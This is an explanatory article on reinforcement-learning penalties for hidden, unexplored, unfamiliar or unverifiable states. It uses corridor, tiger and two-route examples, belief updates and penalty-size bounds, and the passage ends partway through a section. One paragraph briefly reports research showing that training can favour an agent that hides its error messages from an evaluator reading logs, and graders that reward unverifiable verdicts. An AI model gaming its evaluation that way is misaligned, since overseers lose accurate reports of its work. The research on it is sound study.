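# Penalties on states an agent cannot observe or verify: effects on learned behaviour and how to design them

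## States, observations and penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives some information about its surroundings (the environment) and takes an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, called the reward. Designers give positive rewards for outcomes they want the agent to seek and negative rewards, or penalties, for outcomes they want it to avoid. Penalties are a common safety tool. For instance, a designer may subtract reward when a robot hits a wall or when a language model gives a false answer.

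A penalty may depend on a fact the agent cannot perceive, a situation it has never met, or an event no one can check. Agents trained under such penalties may take long detours, check the same thing repeatedly, or stop moving, though designers rarely ask for these behaviours. Explaining them requires a few definitions, most of which can be illustrated with a corridor containing a printer.

### A corridor with four squares

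A corridor has four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with a printer in square 3. A robot can try to move east or west. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching the printer, which ends the run. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses a corridor of this shape as its first example, but the rewards here are illustrative.

The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent perceives it. In this corridor, the state is the robot's square. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has perceived to an action. Today it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

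The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a run. Most designs shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9 and reliable motors, a robot in square 1 receives 0 for its step into square 2 and 10 for its step into square 3, a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. One wasted step at the start would reduce the return to 8.1. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives three interpretations of γ: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an endless sum finite. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, so square 1 has a value of 9 under the policy "always go east".

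Now suppose the floor of square 2 is wet and the designer subtracts 3 whenever the robot steps on it. The trip earns −3 + 9 = 6, which still beats the 0 earned by staying put. If the designer subtracts 12 instead, the trip earns −3, and the best policy is to stay in square 1. The number the designer raised from 3 to 12 is the *penalty coefficient*. Some training methods adjust it automatically to keep the total cost under a limit, in which case it is called a Lagrange multiplier.

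So far the robot has always known its square. A task is a *Markov decision process* (MDP) if the agent receives the full state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent therefore gains nothing from remembering earlier states and actions. A penalty in an MDP may be too large or too small, but the agent can learn exactly where it applies.

### Acting on a belief

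If the robot loses its map position and has only one sensor, which detects only the printer, squares 1, 2 and 4 look identical to it. It now receives an *observation*, which is part of the state and may be noisy, instead of the full state. Such a task is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). Its definition extends that of an MDP with a set of possible observations and the probability of each one given the last action and the state it led to.

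An agent in a POMDP can still reason about where it probably is. Its *belief* is the set of probabilities it should assign to the possible states, given all it has observed and done. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where T gives the probability of moving from s to s′, O gives the probability of the observation in s′, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: predict where the action may have led, then strike out or shrink whatever the observation contradicts.

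Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra worked this through for a robot whose motors go the wrong way one time in ten. The robot starts with a belief of one third each for squares 1, 2 and 4. It tries to go east and does not detect the printer. This rules out square 3, where the printer is, which had a predicted probability of one third. Rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for squares 1 to 4. A second try at going east, again with no printer detected, gives 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Although both observations were the same, the robot should now turn back because it is probably at the east end.

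The agent needs to keep only its belief, because if the belief is computed correctly, no further detail of the history would improve its decisions. The belief also determines how a penalty on an unseen state affects those decisions, since the expected reward of an action is the sum of its rewards in each state, weighted by the belief. Suppose the designer subtracts 3 for every step spent in square 4. After the first blank observation the robot should expect to lose 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, and after the second about 2.2, even though it has perceived nothing of square 4. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra concede that this may look like rewarding an agent for merely believing that it is somewhere good. They answer that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, so the probabilities are the true ones and the sum is the true expected reward. If the model is wrong, the agent weighs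 penalties by the wrong probabilities and cannot detect the error from the formula.

Trained agents rarely carry out this calculation in full. Exact planning over beliefs is PSPACE-hard for tasks of fixed length, so no fast general method is known, and it is undecidable for endless tasks (surveyed in *Belief-State Engine*, 2026). A network with memory can learn a rough substitute for the belief. A network without memory treats each observation as if it were the state, and can perform very badly as a result. In an example from Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey, an agent going from an office to a printer may land in either of two spots that both look like "hall" but call for opposite moves. If it always makes the same move in "hall", it takes infinitely many steps on average. The best memoryless policy chooses at random, going east about 60% of the time.

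### Four kinds of missing knowledge

"Unobserved or unverifiable state" covers at least four situations, and they call for different remedies.

A *hidden-state penalty* is a penalty computed from a part of the state that the policy does not receive. The textbook example is Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's tiger problem, in which an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100 and opening the other gives +10. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, to get a clue that is right 85% of the time. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm with a hidden-state penalty. The policy receives nine numbers (the position and velocity of the hand, and the goal), while the training program subtracts reward when the hand comes near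 either of two pillars that do not appear in those numbers. Unlike the agent in the tiger problem, the arm has no action that gives it a clue. The pillars stand in nearly the same place in every run, so training can store their position in the network's weights, but their thickness and small random drift stay hidden.

**Some states are unknown only because the agent has not looked yet.** In *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026) trained a flying robot with a penalty that counts the small cubes of space within 0.4 metres of the robot that are either occupied or still unknown. An unknown cube adds the same penalty as an occupied one. This is an *unknown-space penalty*, and it differs from the tiger penalty because the agent can often remove it by pointing a camera at the unknown space. *Massive Parallel Deep Reinforcement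 Learning for Active SLAM* (2026) uses a related design for a robot that maps a place while working out its own position in it. The reward falls when the robot's estimate is very uncertain and rises when the uncertainty shrinks.

**The situation never occurred in training.** A driver who learned in the desert can see snow but has no experience of driving on it, and better eyesight would not help. Designers sometimes add an *uncertainty penalty*, which grows as a state becomes less familiar compared with the training data. (The active-mapping penalty just described has a similar name, but it concerns what the robot has failed to sense.) A situation can be both unfamiliar and unobservable. Hao tested the arm on pillars with a radius up to 25 mm larger than in training, which the policy had never encountered and could not perceive.

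An *unverifiable penalty* is a penalty for an event that the agent, or the party who scores it, cannot confirm or rule out. For example, suppose a landlord forbids a tenant to wake the neighbour, but the neighbour never answers the door. Neither tenant nor landlord can find out whether last night's music broke the rule.

The formal model closest to the tenant's position is the monitored MDP, in which rewards always count but a separate "monitor" decides whether the agent sees them. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent stops receiving rewards, but the task has not changed. In another of the paper's examples, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never find out which.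 The paper's algorithm explores for a while and then assumes the worst about whatever remains unobservable, so it avoids the third path even when the chest is there. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can obtain the missing feedback by pressing a button, which incurs a penalty. The best policy never presses it, since the reward at the goal counts either way.

Sometimes the scorer lacks information that the agent may have, unlike in the snake puzzle, where the agent has to guess. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies language models that judge whether code is correct. A grader can check the verdict "correct" only by running tests, so it rewards that verdict even when the program has a fault the tests miss. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), the human evaluator reads a log file instead of watching what the agent did, and training can then favour an agent that hides its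 error messages.

The four cases differ most clearly in who holds the information.

| Case | Policy | Training simulator | Designer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard hidden while acting | No; at best it gets clues | Yes, and computes the penalty from it | Knows the kind of hazard, not always its place | Yes in simulation; in the field perhaps only after harm |
| Place not looked at yet | Not until a sensor covers it | Yes, from the full map | Yes in simulation, no in a new building | Yes, once someone has mapped the place |
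| Situation absent from training | May perceive it, but has no experience of it | No, it never produced the situation | Only if someone foresaw it | Yes, if a test includes it |
| Event nobody can check | No, or only its own side of it | Only if someone built the event into the simulation | Has the rule, lacks the facts | No; has a substitute such as a log or a test result |

A simulator can penalise an agent for something the agent never observes, because the simulator generates the whole state. Malczyk and colleagues compute rewards from a complete map of the simulated space but withhold the map from the policy, which must later fly where no such map exists. State information that is available in training but not at deployment is called privileged information. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) formalises this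 setup. During training the agent may use policies that depend on the true state, but the goal is to find the best policy that depends only on past observations and actions.

The best restricted policy can behave quite differently from an agent with full information. A teacher who sees the tiger opens the safe door without listening, so a student that only copies the teacher gets no examples of listening to learn from. Cai and colleagues show that copying a fully informed teacher can fail to produce a near-optimal policy, and they identify conditions under which it works. The hidden-state penalty affects the policy only through the changes it makes to the weights during training. Once training stops, the penalty usually stops too, but the learned behaviour remains.

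### Detours, checking, standing still and two kinds of oscillation

A *detour* is a route longer than the task alone requires. Hao's arm, for example, travels about 19% further when the reward includes the penalty for coming near the pillars. Whether this is a defect depends on what the extra distance achieves.

*Repeated checking* means spending actions on information about the same thing. In the tiger problem, an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is does best to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If each clue is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises from two to five. So a fair amount of checking can be optimal, and repeated checking is not by itself evidence that anything went wrong.

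The corridor robot stands still when the wet-floor penalty is 12. Designers often try to prevent this kind of behaviour by adding another penalty. *GLST* (2026), on robot navigation, subtracts a constant amount at every step to discourage idling, needless detours and oscillation. The active-mapping design described above leaves out any penalty on slow or circular movement, on the grounds that such terms often create unintended incentives when they conflict with the rest of the reward. Each position is reasonable up to a point, but they cannot both be right for every task.

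*Behavioural oscillation* is going back and forth between places or plans without progress. *CORE Planner* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in an unmapped building that heads for waypoint A because A looks best on its current map. On the way, its sensors update the map, and waypoint B, behind it, now looks best. The robot turns round, the map changes again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Kong and colleagues attribute this to planners that score each option from the current map alone, with no record of where the robot has been, so they give the policy a count of its past visits to each place. Oscillation can therefore occur without a penalty on a hidden state. When an agent wavers under such a penalty, the cause may be a lack of memory, and an experiment has to distinguish these causes before the wavering can be attributed to the penalty.

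*Training oscillation* is different: return or safety cost swings up and down during training as the weights change. Hidden state can also contribute to this. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore report that in some simple environments with hidden state, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action in each state, oscillates instead of settling.

Behavioural oscillation and training oscillation are easy to confuse, partly because papers call both "oscillation". Behavioural oscillation occurs while the agent acts, and it continues if an engineer freezes the weights. Training oscillation occurs across thousands of updates, so a frozen copy of the agent cannot show it. Either can occur without the other. Training can settle smoothly on a policy that paces between two doors forever. The safety cost can also swing from week to week during training even though each policy walks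 in a straight line, some of them through the hazard. More memory or better sensing may stop the pacing, while unstable training may need smaller updates or a steadier penalty coefficient.

Evidence on these effects comes from proofs and experiments. The proofs describe the best possible policy, regardless of whether a particular learning method would find it. They cover the best response to a penalty the agent cannot see, how large a penalty must be, and the extra rewards (potential-based shaping) that leave the best policy unchanged. The experiments test actual learners. Some use gridworlds, small artificial mazes in which a researcher can often compute the best policy exactly and compare it with what the agent learned. Others study simulated and physical robots, instability during training on benchmarks, and language models that cannot check their own answers.

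## What the best policy does when it cannot see the penalised state

An agent that cannot see a hazard makes the same choice whether or not the hazard is there. The best policy weighs the penalty by the probability that the hazard is present, given what the agent has observed so far. This can lead to detours, refusals to move and repeated checks even when nothing went wrong in training.

### A hidden penalty acts as an average cost

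Suppose a designer subtracts P from the reward whenever the agent enters a hazardous state that its observations do not identify. The policy receives only the history of what the agent has seen and done, so it treats all runs with the same history alike, even though the next action leads into the hazard in only some of them. If the action leads into the hazard in a fraction p of these runs, its average penalty is p × P. The belief-weighted sum of rewards gives the same result, −p × P, when each hazardous state has a reward of −P and the others have zero.

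Summing these averages over all steps and histories shows that any policy that acts on its history has the same expected return whether the designer subtracts P for each actual hit or p × P every time, even when there is no hit. The two schemes rank all such policies in the same order, so they have the same best policy.

Suppose ten doors look alike and one hides a hazard with a penalty of 100. An agent that could see the hazard would avoid that door and use the other nine freely. An agent that cannot see it should act as if every door carried a penalty of 10. The designer meant to rule out one door but has in effect penalised all ten. Whether the agent accepts that penalty, takes another route or gives up depends on what else is available.

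### Two routes to one goal

A robot stands at a fork. Reaching the goal is worth 20 and each step costs 1, with no discounting. The direct route takes 4 steps and has a hidden hazard on it with probability 0.1. The detour takes 10 steps and has one with probability 0.05. Hitting a hazard costs P but does not end the trip. The robot can also stand still, which is worth 0. (The numbers are illustrative.)

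The direct route is worth 20 − 4 − 0.1P = 16 − 0.1P, and the detour is worth 20 − 10 − 0.05P = 10 − 0.05P. The two are equal when 0.05P = 6, at P = 120. Between 120 and 200 the detour is the best policy. Above 200 the detour's value is negative, so the best policy is to stand still.

Suppose a hit really does harm worth 40, but the designer has set P to some other number. The last column below gives the true value of the robot's resulting behaviour.

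| Penalty P | Direct route | Detour | Best choice | True worth of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 8 | Direct | 12 |
| 100 | 6 | 5 | Direct | 12 |
| 150 | 1 | 2.5 | Detour | 8 |
| 250 | −9 | −2.5 | Stand still | 0 |

A penalty up to three times the true harm loses nothing here. Between three and five times, it loses 4 per trip, because the robot walks six extra steps to avoid a harm worth less than the walk. Above five times, it loses all 12. Behaviour changes in jumps, so a designer who sees the robot take the direct route cannot tell whether P is 5 or 115, and a small increase may turn the robot round.

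The first threshold is the extra steps divided by the reduction in risk, or 6 / 0.05 = 120. The reduction in risk matters as much as the penalty. If the detour were just as likely to hold a hazard as the direct route, it would never be worth taking, and the robot would switch from the direct route to standing still at P = 160. A robot that takes a longer route therefore either has some evidence that the route is safer or has learned something wrong.

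Two designs with the same best policy can be very different to learn from. At P = 100 the direct route is better by only 1. On that route, a robot in training receives 0 on most trips and −100 on one in ten, rather than the average cost of 10 each time. The standard deviation is 30 on the direct route and about 22 on the detour, so the robot would need about 5,500 trips on each route to bring the standard error of the measured gap down to half the true gap. Near a threshold, a trained robot can therefore settle on either route by chance.

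### Paying for a look

So far the robot has had no way to find out whether the direct route is safe. The example now adds one action at the fork, a look that takes 2 steps and shows for certain whether the route is safe.

Nine times in ten the look shows a clear route, and the trip is worth 20 − 2 − 4 = 14. One time in ten it shows a hazard. The robot then takes the detour, for 8 − 0.05P, or stays where it is, having spent 2. While P is below 200 the detour is the better of these, and looking is worth

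0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × (8 − 0.05P) = 13.4 − 0.005P.

Looking first beats walking straight ahead, which is worth 16 − 0.1P, once P exceeds 2.6 / 0.095, or about 27. When P is above 200, the robot stays put whenever it finds a hazard, and looking is worth 0.9 × 14 − 0.1 × 2 = 12.4. The best policy is therefore worth 12.4 at any penalty above 200, whereas without the look it was worth nothing.

The same holds for the true harm of 40. The best response to a harm of that size is to look and then take the detour if necessary, which is worth 13.2. A robot trained with P = 1,000,000 looks and gives up if it finds a hazard, so it earns 12.4 and loses 0.8 per trip. Without the look an oversized penalty could lose 12. An undersized penalty now does slightly more damage than an enormous one, since with P below 27 the robot never looks, earns 12 and loses 1.2. (How large a penalty must be to prevent hits altogether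 is a separate question, with its own proofs.)

Checking caps the damage from a large P because the robot no longer risks incurring the penalty. Kaelbling and colleagues connect this to the "value of information": an agent should act to become more certain only when the gain in value exceeds the reward it gives up. At P = 40, knowing whether the direct route is safe raises the robot's expected value by 3.2, and looking reduces its reward by 2. Hao's robot arm has no action that reveals the pillars, so nothing comparable limits the effect of a large penalty on it.

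The cap depends on how reliable each look is. Suppose a look misses a hazard one time in ten, never raises a false alarm, and errs independently of the others. After one all-clear, the probability of a hazard is still about 0.011, so a large P still means a large expected penalty. A second look is worthwhile once P exceeds about 220, a third at about 2,000 and a fourth at about 20,000, or roughly one more look for each tenfold rise in the penalty. An eighth look is never worthwhile, because eight looks use up more reward than the trip earns, so somewhere past P = 150 million the robot stands still again. If the misses have a common cause, such as a dirty lens, further looks add nothing, and standing still becomes the best policy at about P = 1,260.

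A robot that checks the same spot three times under a penalty of 5,000 may be following the best policy for its reward. To make it check less, the designer would have to lower the penalty, improve the sensor or make the misses rarer. Penalising each check would bring back the point at which the robot will not move.

### Noisy readings at the fork

Take the look away and put a sensor at the fork that gives free readings, each an alarm or an all-clear, each correct 80% of the time. Fix P at 100. The robot starts with a belief of 0.1 that the direct route holds a hazard. After one alarm, the belief formula gives

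0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

After one all-clear, the probability of the penalised state is 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03. An alarm and an all-clear, in either order, cancel exactly and leave the probability at 0.1.

| Readings so far | Belief in a hazard | Direct route | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 6 | 5 | Direct |
| One alarm | 0.31 | −14.8 | 5 | Detour |
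| One all-clear | 0.03 | 13.3 | 5 | Direct |
| One of each | 0.10 | 6 | 5 | Direct |

The direct route is better whenever the belief is below 0.11, and the robot starts just below that. One alarm makes the detour better, and one all-clear then makes the direct route better again. If the robot follows whichever route is better after each reading, it can walk out, return and walk out again, even though each choice is justified by its belief at the time.

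The size of the penalty determines how much evidence the robot needs to change its action. The direct route beats the detour when the belief is below 0.05 + 6/P. At P = 20 this threshold is 0.35, so one alarm is not enough to make the robot switch to the detour. At P = 1,000 the robot never takes the detour, and it needs two all-clears before it sets out. At that penalty, it wavers between setting out and staying at the fork.

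A planner that takes future readings into account does not waver like this. Suppose the agent must wait one step for each reading. Working backwards through the possible readings shows that the best policy at P = 100 is to wait at the fork, go direct once all-clears outnumber alarms by two, and take the detour once alarms outnumber all-clears by three. This policy is worth about 10.9, compared with 6 for leaving at once. Rules that wait slightly less do almost as well.

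Kaelbling and colleagues find the same preference for waiting in the tiger problem. With one action left, an agent that thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door should listen, for a reward of −1, rather than open a door, which averages −45. It should open a door only if the probability of a tiger behind it is below 0.1. With two actions left, it should never open a door first, whatever its belief. Opening a door places the tiger behind a random door again, so the agent would take its last action without any information about where the tiger is.

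Wavering that comes from a correct belief also dies out. If the direct route is safe and readings keep coming, then in three out of four runs the alarms never outnumber the all-clears, so the robot never turns towards the detour. On average, it makes one such turn every three runs. Endless back-and-forth motion, which some robots show in experiments, needs another explanation. The hazard may move, the sensor may repeat the same mistake, or the robot may not remember its readings.

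### Policies without memory

At P = 100, a robot that acts only on its latest reading, going direct after an all-clear and taking the detour after an alarm, gets a value of 11.1 however many readings the sensor supplies. A robot that keeps count of all its readings gets 12.9 with three readings and 13.8 with five. With more readings, its value approaches 14.9, the value of knowing the state for certain.

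Places that look alike cause more trouble than repeated readings do. In the office-and-printer example, where two halls look identical, the best random rule goes east with probability 2 − √2, about 0.59. The robot therefore takes the wrong turn 41% of the time in one hall and 59% in the other. Finding the best memoryless rule is also NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known, even though such a rule looks simpler than one with memory.

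A hidden penalty makes this much worse, as a simplified version shows. Call the halls A and B. The robot starts in either with equal probability. In A the right move is east, and moving west takes it onto a wet floor that costs P. In B the right move is west, and moving east is merely a dead end. Every move costs 1, and a wrong move brings the robot back to the hall it left. Let q be the probability of going east. The expected cost is

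½ × [1/q + P(1 − q)/q + 1/(1 − q)],

where the first two terms belong to A and the third to B. Setting the derivative to zero gives q/(1 − q) = √(1 + P), and the lowest expected cost is 1 + √(1 + P).

With no penalty, the robot goes east half the time and needs two tries on average in either hall. With P = 99, it goes east ten times out of eleven. In B, which has no wet floor, it then needs eleven tries on average. The penalty on a wet floor in one hall makes the robot bump repeatedly into a dead end in the other. Learners in small gridworlds can get stuck between two cells in a similar way.

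Remembering one move is enough to remove the problem. A robot that can do this goes east first. If it comes back, it must be in B, and it goes west. It never touches the wet floor and takes 1.5 moves on average, whatever P is. If a designer saw the memoryless robot bumping into the dead end and added a penalty for bumping, the best q would move back towards one half, and the robot would step on the wet floor more often.

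### Penalties that no observation reveals

In the examples above, the robot could do or sense something relevant to the hazard. When it cannot, the average penalty p × P still identifies the best policy if somebody supplies p, but experience can never correct p.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies rewards that an agent cannot observe. One example is a donor in Dominica who gives money to save someone from malaria in Africa and usually never sees the result. Replacing the unseen reward with its expected value leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, as in the derivation above, but it changes the *regret*, which is how much an agent loses compared with a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start.

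In the two-route example with P = 40 and no look, the robot takes the direct route, with an expected score of 12. A reference agent that knows whether the direct route is safe has an expected score of 15.2, so the regret is 3.2 per trip. If the same hazard stays in place for years and the robot never feels a hit, the regret stays at 3.2. Once the penalty is replaced by its average, the reference agent also receives only the average penalty, so both score 12 and the regret is zero. The robot has learned nothing and the hazard is as harmful as before, but a designer who judges training by the averaged reward will see no problem.

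Kosoy's minimal case has two possible worlds that produce identical observations, and each of the two available actions is right in only one of them. No agent can learn which action to take, even with unlimited attempts and no irreversible outcomes, because the reward depends on a difference between the worlds that the agent cannot detect by any experiment.

Her remedy is to restrict rewards to what she calls *instrumental reward functions*. She defines a state by the probability of each observable result of anything the agent might try from there. Two states with the same probabilities count as one state and must receive the same reward. A random mixture of two states must receive the average of their rewards, because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a lottery between them. She proves that a reward function satisfies these conditions (and a continuity condition) exactly when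 some experiment that is certain to end gives, on average, a correct estimate of the reward in the state where it began.

A penalty for stepping on a wet floor passes this test if the robot has any way to check whether the floor is wet, but a tenant's penalty for waking a neighbour who never answers the door fails it. Even when a penalty passes, checking the state can interfere with the task. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent pulls levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see the result, but doing so sets the machinery moving and ruins the paperclips. The agent's estimate is correct for the moment the shutter opened, but it must keep the shutter closed most of the time to have any paperclips.

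An agent may not know a state's reward even when it can see the state fully. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight sees every ball but does not know which metal is heavier until it weighs one. Kosoy proves a bound on regret for cases like this, where the agent has to learn the reward. The agent in her proof alternates ordinary episodes with interludes in which it only runs the experiment that estimates the reward. Her framework does not cover rewards for what happens after the agent is destroyed, such as a bodyguard robot's reward for a client who survives because the robot blocked a bullet.

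In a monitored MDP, a monitor decides whether the agent sees each reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a task "hopeless" if the agent can never observe any reward. Many algorithms encourage exploration by adding a bonus to actions they have tried only a few times, and the bonus shrinks with the number of tries. In a monitored MDP, the useful count is the number of times the agent has observed the reward. If the monitor never reveals a reward, that count stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks, so, as Kazemipour and colleagues point out, an optimistic agent will keep trying to observe the reward forever. An exploration bonus alone can therefore make an agent check the same thing endlessly, even when nothing is penalised.

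The algorithm assumes the worst about unobserved rewards. On its own, this would make the agent avoid rewards that are merely hard to observe, so a second exploration routine makes it seek those out first. The result is the *minimax-optimal* policy, the best policy for the worst environment that fits the agent's observations. This policy does not need the probability p, but it can be much more cautious as a result. In the two-route example, suppose the robot can never observe a penalty on either route. A robot that uses the probabilities 0.1 and 0.05 stands still when P is above 200, while a minimax robot treats a hit as certain and stands still when P is above 16. If P is set to the true harm of 40, the minimax robot gives up a trip worth 12. Whether this is prudent depends on how much the designer trusts the estimate of p, which neither calculation can determine.

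Some checking is needed only during training. In the button example from *Beyond Optimism*, the agent has to press the button during training to learn that the best policy never presses it. Someone who sees that a trained agent never checks therefore learns little about how it became safe.

### Memory that discards the penalised fact

A trained network keeps only a summary of the history. One natural summary gives, for each sequence of actions the agent might take next, the probability of each sequence of observations. This summary, called a *predictive state representation*, never refers to hidden states. It contains everything needed to forecast what the agent will observe, but not always enough to work out the expected penalty.

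A summary of the agent's history that only forecasts its observations can leave out information needed to predict reward. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) proves this with an environment that has only one possible observation. The forecasts are certain and never change, whatever the agent does, but its actions still change its position and the reward it should expect. For example, a robot with no sensors can tell when it is about to reach a wet patch in a corridor by counting its steps, but sensor forecasts would not include that information.

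Baisero and Amato also give an exact condition for a predictive summary to lose no information about rewards. Suppose one table has a row for each hidden state and a column for the probability of each test result (a possible future sequence of observations, given the actions). A second table has the same rows and a column for the reward of each action. The summary can express the rewards as a weighted sum of its forecasts if and only if each column of the second table is a weighted sum of columns of the first. In particular, two hidden states that give identical forecasts must have identical rewards.

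In one case study, an agent in a corridor of five cells earns a reward for picking up a load at one end and another for dropping it at the other. Carrying the load changes the rewards but not the observations, so the predictive summary treats "loaded" and "unloaded" as the same state. The closest rewards it can express give half a point at either end regardless of the load. The best policy under those rewards is to walk to one end and stay there, although the true task requires shuttling between the two ends. Over runs of 100 steps, that policy earned 0.6 in the true task, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for moving at random.

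Of the 63 small benchmark problems they tested, 8 failed the condition. In one of these, a tiger problem in which the agent must also stand up, the policy based on the approximate rewards earned exactly 0 in every run, which suggests that the agent never opened a door. The best policy earned about 49. The benchmarks are tiny by current standards, so 8 in 63 is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate in real systems. But the mechanism is general, because training a network's memory only to predict the next observation does not favour keeping a distinction that matters only to the penalty.

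Baisero and Amato repair the summary by adding predictions of reward to the predictions of observations. They could solve six of their eight test problems, and in those six the repaired version matched the true best policy. An older fix shows the agent its rewards as if they were observations. They reject it because the agent could then infer the hidden state from the reward, and it may not receive rewards after training. In the two-route example, a robot that observed its penalties would learn at the first hit that the route was dangerous, but it would no longer get this information once the designer switched the reward off.

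### Policies that still need the reward after training

Using the average penalty p × P also assumes that penalties add up. For example, a robot might carry a vase that survives one knock but not two. The second knock matters far more than the first, so the best route depends on whether the first has already happened. If the robot cannot feel knocks, it lacks this information, however well it was trained.

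Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, make this point for agents that combine several objectives in a non-linear way. In their example, the agent's score is the lower of its totals on two objectives. The first step gives 4 points to one objective at random, and at the second step the agent chooses which objective gets 4 more. An agent that saw the first reward chooses the other objective and always scores 4, while one that did not see it guesses wrong half the time, scoring 0, and averages 2.

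An agent of this kind must keep receiving its rewards after training, because its policy takes the running total as an input. Ordinary agents, whose objective is simply the sum of rewards, do not need this. In a fully deterministic environment, or one that gives reward only on the last step, the running total may add no information to the agent's state, in which case the agent does not need it. Elsewhere this requirement can be hard to meet, because designers often compute rewards from equipment that exists only in the laboratory, such as motion-capture systems and thermal cameras, or from variables inside a simulator.

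Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to estimate the missing rewards. In their example, the model's estimate would be the average first reward, 2 points on each objective. An agent trained on the real rewards has never seen that total and still has to guess, so it averages a score of 2. The example also includes a safer first action that always leads to 3 points on each objective. An agent that sees its rewards does not need this action because it can reach 4, but it is the best choice for an agent that will not see them. Vamplew and Foale therefore warn that the agent must train on the estimated rewards from the beginning, or it will not find the safer action.

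## Proofs about how large a penalty should be

Designers often guess how large a penalty should be. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, one baseline learner gets a penalty of 1 for leaving the safe region and another gets a penalty of 1,000. Several proofs instead give a lower bound, a size above which the best policy avoids every failure it can avoid. The proofs assume that the agent sees the state. When it doesn't, some of them no longer apply, and a penalty can be too large as well as too small.

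### Failures that become unavoidable before they happen

When a car is travelling too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, the driver can no longer prevent a collision, so the collision penalty has to change a choice the driver makes several steps earlier. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) divides states on this basis. *Failure states* are those the designer forbids. Doomed states are those from which failure will follow whatever the agent does. The remaining states are safe, meaning that the agent can avoid failure forever from them, and together they make up the *viability kernel*.

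Massiani and colleagues consider systems without randomness in which a doomed state leads to failure within T steps. They prove that a finite penalty is always enough. Above a threshold p*, every optimal policy avoids failure from every safe state, and it earns as much as any policy that avoids failure can. For a system that moves in steps, the threshold is

p* = [R × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in) / γ − V] / γ^T.

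Here R is the highest reward available in a doomed state, and V is the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe policy. The term r_in is the lowest reward for a step that ends in a safe state, and r_out is the highest reward for a step that does not.

Suppose every step earns between −1 and 0. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 112 is enough if failure follows within 10 steps, and 167 if it follows within 50. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the formula gives about 2,160. The required penalty grows because the formula divides by γ^T, which offsets the discounting of a penalty that arrives up to T steps later. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest doomed state in a chain, if the designer can identify it.

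Their simplest example is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and because of a badly chosen reward it earns 1 per unit of time while falling off. With the plotted settings, a robot at the edge gets −0.99 for walking to the far end and 0.63 − 0.37p for falling, where p is the penalty. A penalty above 4.4 therefore keeps it on the shelf. If the fall takes three times as long, the threshold rises to 39.

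Once the penalty is large enough that a policy that never fails has the highest return, increasing it further does not change the best policy. A larger penalty lowers the return of every policy that can fail, but doesn't affect policies that never fail because they never incur it.

The threshold also depends on how the designer rewards the task. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simple model of a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the right height at rest, any penalty above zero is enough. If the satellite instead earns 1 for being near that height at any speed, some states from which it can no longer avoid failure become attractive, and the penalty has to reach 111. Subtracting reward for speed and thrust makes some safe states unattractive, and the penalty then has to reach 136.

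These results apply to exact values. In practice, a very large penalty can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems, so Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. A neural network uses the same weights to estimate the values of safe and doomed states, so a large penalty on doomed states can distort its estimates for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a network estimates the values.

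### A cost computed from the range of rewards

Computing p* requires the lowest value of any safe state, which designers rarely know. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, need only the lowest and highest rewards per step (r_min and r_max), the discount factor, and H, the longest time from an unsafe action to failure. In their setup an agent that fails stays in the failure state and receives −K at every step from then on. Under their Lemma 3.1, if

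K > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max,

then every action that leads to a safe state has a higher value than every action that does not.

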